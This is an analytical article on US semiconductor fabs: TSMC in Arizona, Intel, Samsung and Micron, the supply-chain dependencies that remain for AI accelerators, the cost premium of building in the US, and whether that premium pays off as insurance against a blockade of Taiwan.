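About 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once it has built all the fabs it has announced, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave the same figure in 2025, when the planned investment was $100 billion smaller. TSMC is also building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, so the extra investment may not have raised Arizona's share. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

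Arizona also gets each process later than Taiwan. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Taiwan began making 2-nanometre chips in volume at the end of 2025, about four years before the likely start in Arizona. TSMC's next process, A14, should reach volume production in 2028, but has no date for Arizona. The delay limits which AI processors Arizona can make. Its first fab can make those for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which use a 4-nanometre-class process, but it can't make the 3-nanometre processors for Rubin until the second fab opens. The older accelerators would still be very useful in a crisis if no others were available.

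Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the first fab in 2026. If those chips average 100 square millimetres and each wafer gives 550 good ones, they take about 180,000 wafers a year. At 21 accelerators per wafer, that many wafers could supply nearly 3.8 million accelerators. The chip sizes are a guess, and some of Apple's chips are probably much smaller. Even so, in an emergency the United States could get a lot of AI processors by switching wafers from phone chips to accelerators, provided someone could package them.

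#### Intel, Samsung and Micron

Intel is the only American company that develops and makes leading-edge logic chips. In 2025 it began production on its 18A process at a new Arizona fab, starting with its own laptop processors. That gives the United States a process that doesn't depend on research in Taiwan, but a company that designs AI chips would have to adapt its design to 18A, which usually takes years. In February 2025, Intel delayed the first fab at a large site planned in Ohio to 2030 or 2031.

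Samsung already makes older chips in Austin. In July 2025, Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of AI chips from Samsung's Taylor fab. Samsung develops its processes in South Korea, so the Taylor fab would protect buyers against trouble in Taiwan but less well against trouble in Korea.

Micron matters because it makes HBM. Though American, it makes its most advanced DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Its Idaho fab should start making advanced DRAM in the United States in 2027, and it plans to package HBM there too. A larger site in New York isn't due to produce chips until about 2030.

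### What an Arizona accelerator still needs from abroad

A fab in Phoenix probably gets its blank wafers from a Japanese or Taiwanese company and its photoresist from Japan, and it prints the finest layers with ASML's machines. In late 2026 TSMC still has no advanced packaging plant in Arizona, so the finished dies usually go to Taiwan, where TSMC joins them to memory from South Korea. The accelerator may then cross the Pacific again to reach an American data centre.

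| Input | Main source in late 2026 | Funded plan in the United States | Likely dependence around 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Netherlands | None for a complete scanner | Unchanged |
| Wafers and chemicals | Largely Japan, with Taiwan and others | New wafer plant in Texas, some suppliers in Arizona | High, especially for photoresist |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Micron's fabs, SK Hynix's packaging plant | Lower, but still high |
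| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC and Amkor plants in Arizona | Much lower if both open on time |
| Process research | Taiwan for TSMC's processes | TSMC research centre in Arizona | High, except for Intel's processes |

Investment can close the gap in packaging sooner than the other gaps. Amkor is building a $7 billion plant near Phoenix and aims to start production in 2028, about when TSMC's own packaging plant may open. Until then, Intel's packaging lines in New Mexico offer a partial alternative. Wei told investors in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing method. But designers have to plan a die's layout and connections for Intel's method in advance, so they can't simply send Intel dies made for TSMC's CoWoS.

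Packaging more HBM in the United States doesn't necessarily mean making more of its DRAM there. SK Hynix's plant in Indiana, an investment of more than $4 billion, will stack and package DRAM dies that the company makes in Asia. If Korean fabs stopped, the plant would soon run out of dies. Micron's Idaho fab would protect supply much better, though Micron couldn't replace SK Hynix and Samsung together. If Micron had 21 percent of the HBM market and made half of its HBM in the United States, American fabs would supply only about 10 percent of the world's HBM.

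No comparable plan exists for lithography. In 2025, the Commerce Department offered up to $150 million to xLight, an American start-up developing a new kind of EUV light source. If the light source works, it could give the United States more influence over an important part of the machine, but ASML would still have to build the rest. Adding fabs in Arizona increases the number of EUV machines in the United States that need ASML's parts and engineers.

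Losing Taiwan's research would take longer to affect supply. Engineers in Phoenix could keep running the processes they already have, and the City of Phoenix reports that the first fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. They would find it much harder to develop the next process, because TSMC needs five to seven years to develop one and bring it to high-volume production. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona, but Taiwan's government has promised to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026).

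If Taiwan's fabs stopped today, American fabs could supply plenty of processor dies for older accelerators, but the United States could package few of them. By about 2030, American fabs might sustain a substantial minority of normal production if the packaging plants open and Korea can still ship memory. They would protect AI developers much less from a halt in Korean production, and almost not at all from the loss of ASML.

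### What American fabs cost

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2020 that building and running a fab for ten years cost about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan. They attributed 40 to 70 percent of the gap to foreign subsidies. The association represents American chip companies and was campaigning for subsidies for them, but later evidence suggests the estimate wasn't wildly wrong. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab would cost AMD between 5 and 20 percent more.

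TSMC doesn't publish the cost of an Arizona wafer. It does say that new overseas fabs will lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the next few years and by 3 to 4 points later. Let *d* be this reduction as a share of revenue, *x* the overseas fabs' share of revenue, and *c* the cost of producing a dollar's worth of chips in Taiwan. If prices are the same everywhere, the cost of overseas production relative to Taiwan is

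$$k = 1 + \frac{d}{x \times c}$$

TSMC's recent gross margin of about 66 percent suggests that *c* is roughly 0.31 before the overseas fabs pull the margin down. With *d* at 2.5 points, overseas production costs about 40 percent more if it provides a fifth of revenue, and 80 percent more if it provides a tenth. The share is probably below a tenth now, which would imply an even larger gap. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with what Su said about prices, so much of the margin reduction is probably the cost of starting up new fabs. The reduction also includes the effect of fabs in Japan and Germany, not only Arizona.

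TSMC Arizona's results are a poor guide for the same reason. Its profit fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (about $1.3 million) in the third, according to Taiwan News. Investors blamed the cost of preparing the second fab, which was not yet producing chips for sale. The first fab seems to be doing better than TSMC expected. During 2025 the company lowered its estimate of how much overseas fabs would reduce that year's margin, from 2–3 percentage points to 1–2, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

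Customers pay part of the difference. Wei said in October that TSMC would vary its prices by place of production as well as by technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. AI chip designers can afford higher wafer prices more easily than most customers, because logic wafers are a small part of their component costs.

### Is the extra cost worthwhile insurance?

TSMC expects revenue of about $176 billion in 2026, so a margin loss of 2.5 points costs it about $4.4 billion a year. If the whole $265 billion earned the 35 percent credit, taxpayers would pay $93 billion, or about $9 billion a year over ten years. The true figure should be lower, since some spending won't qualify. Together these costs come to less than $14 billion a year. If a blockade of Taiwan has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost the world $5.9 trillion, the expected loss is $59 billion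 a year. American fabs would be worth their cost if they prevented about 23 percent of that loss.

In 2026, US fabs wouldn't come close to preventing enough of the damage from a blockade of Taiwan to pay for themselves, because the country has so little advanced packaging. They might by the early 2030s, when 30 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity could be in Arizona, but a blockade would also stop many older chips that Arizona doesn't make. The result depends heavily on the assumed risk of a blockade. At 3 percent a year, the fabs would need to prevent only about 8 percent of the damage to pay for themselves, while at 0.2 percent they couldn't do so even if they prevented all of it.

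Supporters can fairly answer that running fabs also trains engineers and attracts suppliers, which would make it easier to expand quickly in an emergency. A country with no leading-edge fabs would have to develop that workforce and supplier base during the emergency. Taiwanese companies, mainly in chips and AI servers, plan another $20 billion of investment in the United States, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026).

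Critics are right that a fab opening in 2031 offers no protection before then. Some people in Taiwan also worry that the United States would have less reason to defend the island if it could make its own chips. American fabs would then increase the risk of the disruption they are meant to guard against. This worry seems premature while TSMC is building 13 plants in Taiwan and keeping its newest processes there, but it could become more serious in the 2030s.

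The stronger criticism is that the money could buy more security if more of it went to the scarcest inputs. American wafer capacity is already well ahead of American packaging and HBM capacity. Until those catch up, spending an extra billion dollars on packaging would probably protect more AI compute than spending it on a sixth wafer fab. Stockpiling HBM could also help, since memory chips keep well, but shortages make that very expensive now.

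### Do American fabs help American equipment makers?

A new fab needs hundreds of tools from Applied, Lam and KLA whether it is built in Arizona or Taiwan. The American equipment makers gain sales only if chipmakers buy more tools in total. The fab's location matters more for service jobs than for equipment sales.

Suppose TSMC spends 65 percent of its $265 billion on tools over ten years, and American companies get 40 percent of that. They would earn nearly $7 billion a year, or about 8 percent of the three big firms' combined revenue at their latest quarterly rate. If TSMC would have built four-fifths of that capacity in Taiwan anyway, the extra sales would be only about $1.4 billion a year. That would be useful, but much less than the same firms earn in China.

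If governments push TSMC, Intel and Samsung each to build in the United States, the competing chipmakers may end up with more total capacity than they would have chosen. Equipment makers would benefit while the fabs were being built, then lose sales if the spare capacity led chipmakers to cut orders. The tax credit may help equipment makers more dependably, since it also covers factories that make chip equipment. Even with the credit, they have to weigh building a factory in the United States against building one in Singapore or Malaysia, closer to most of their customers.
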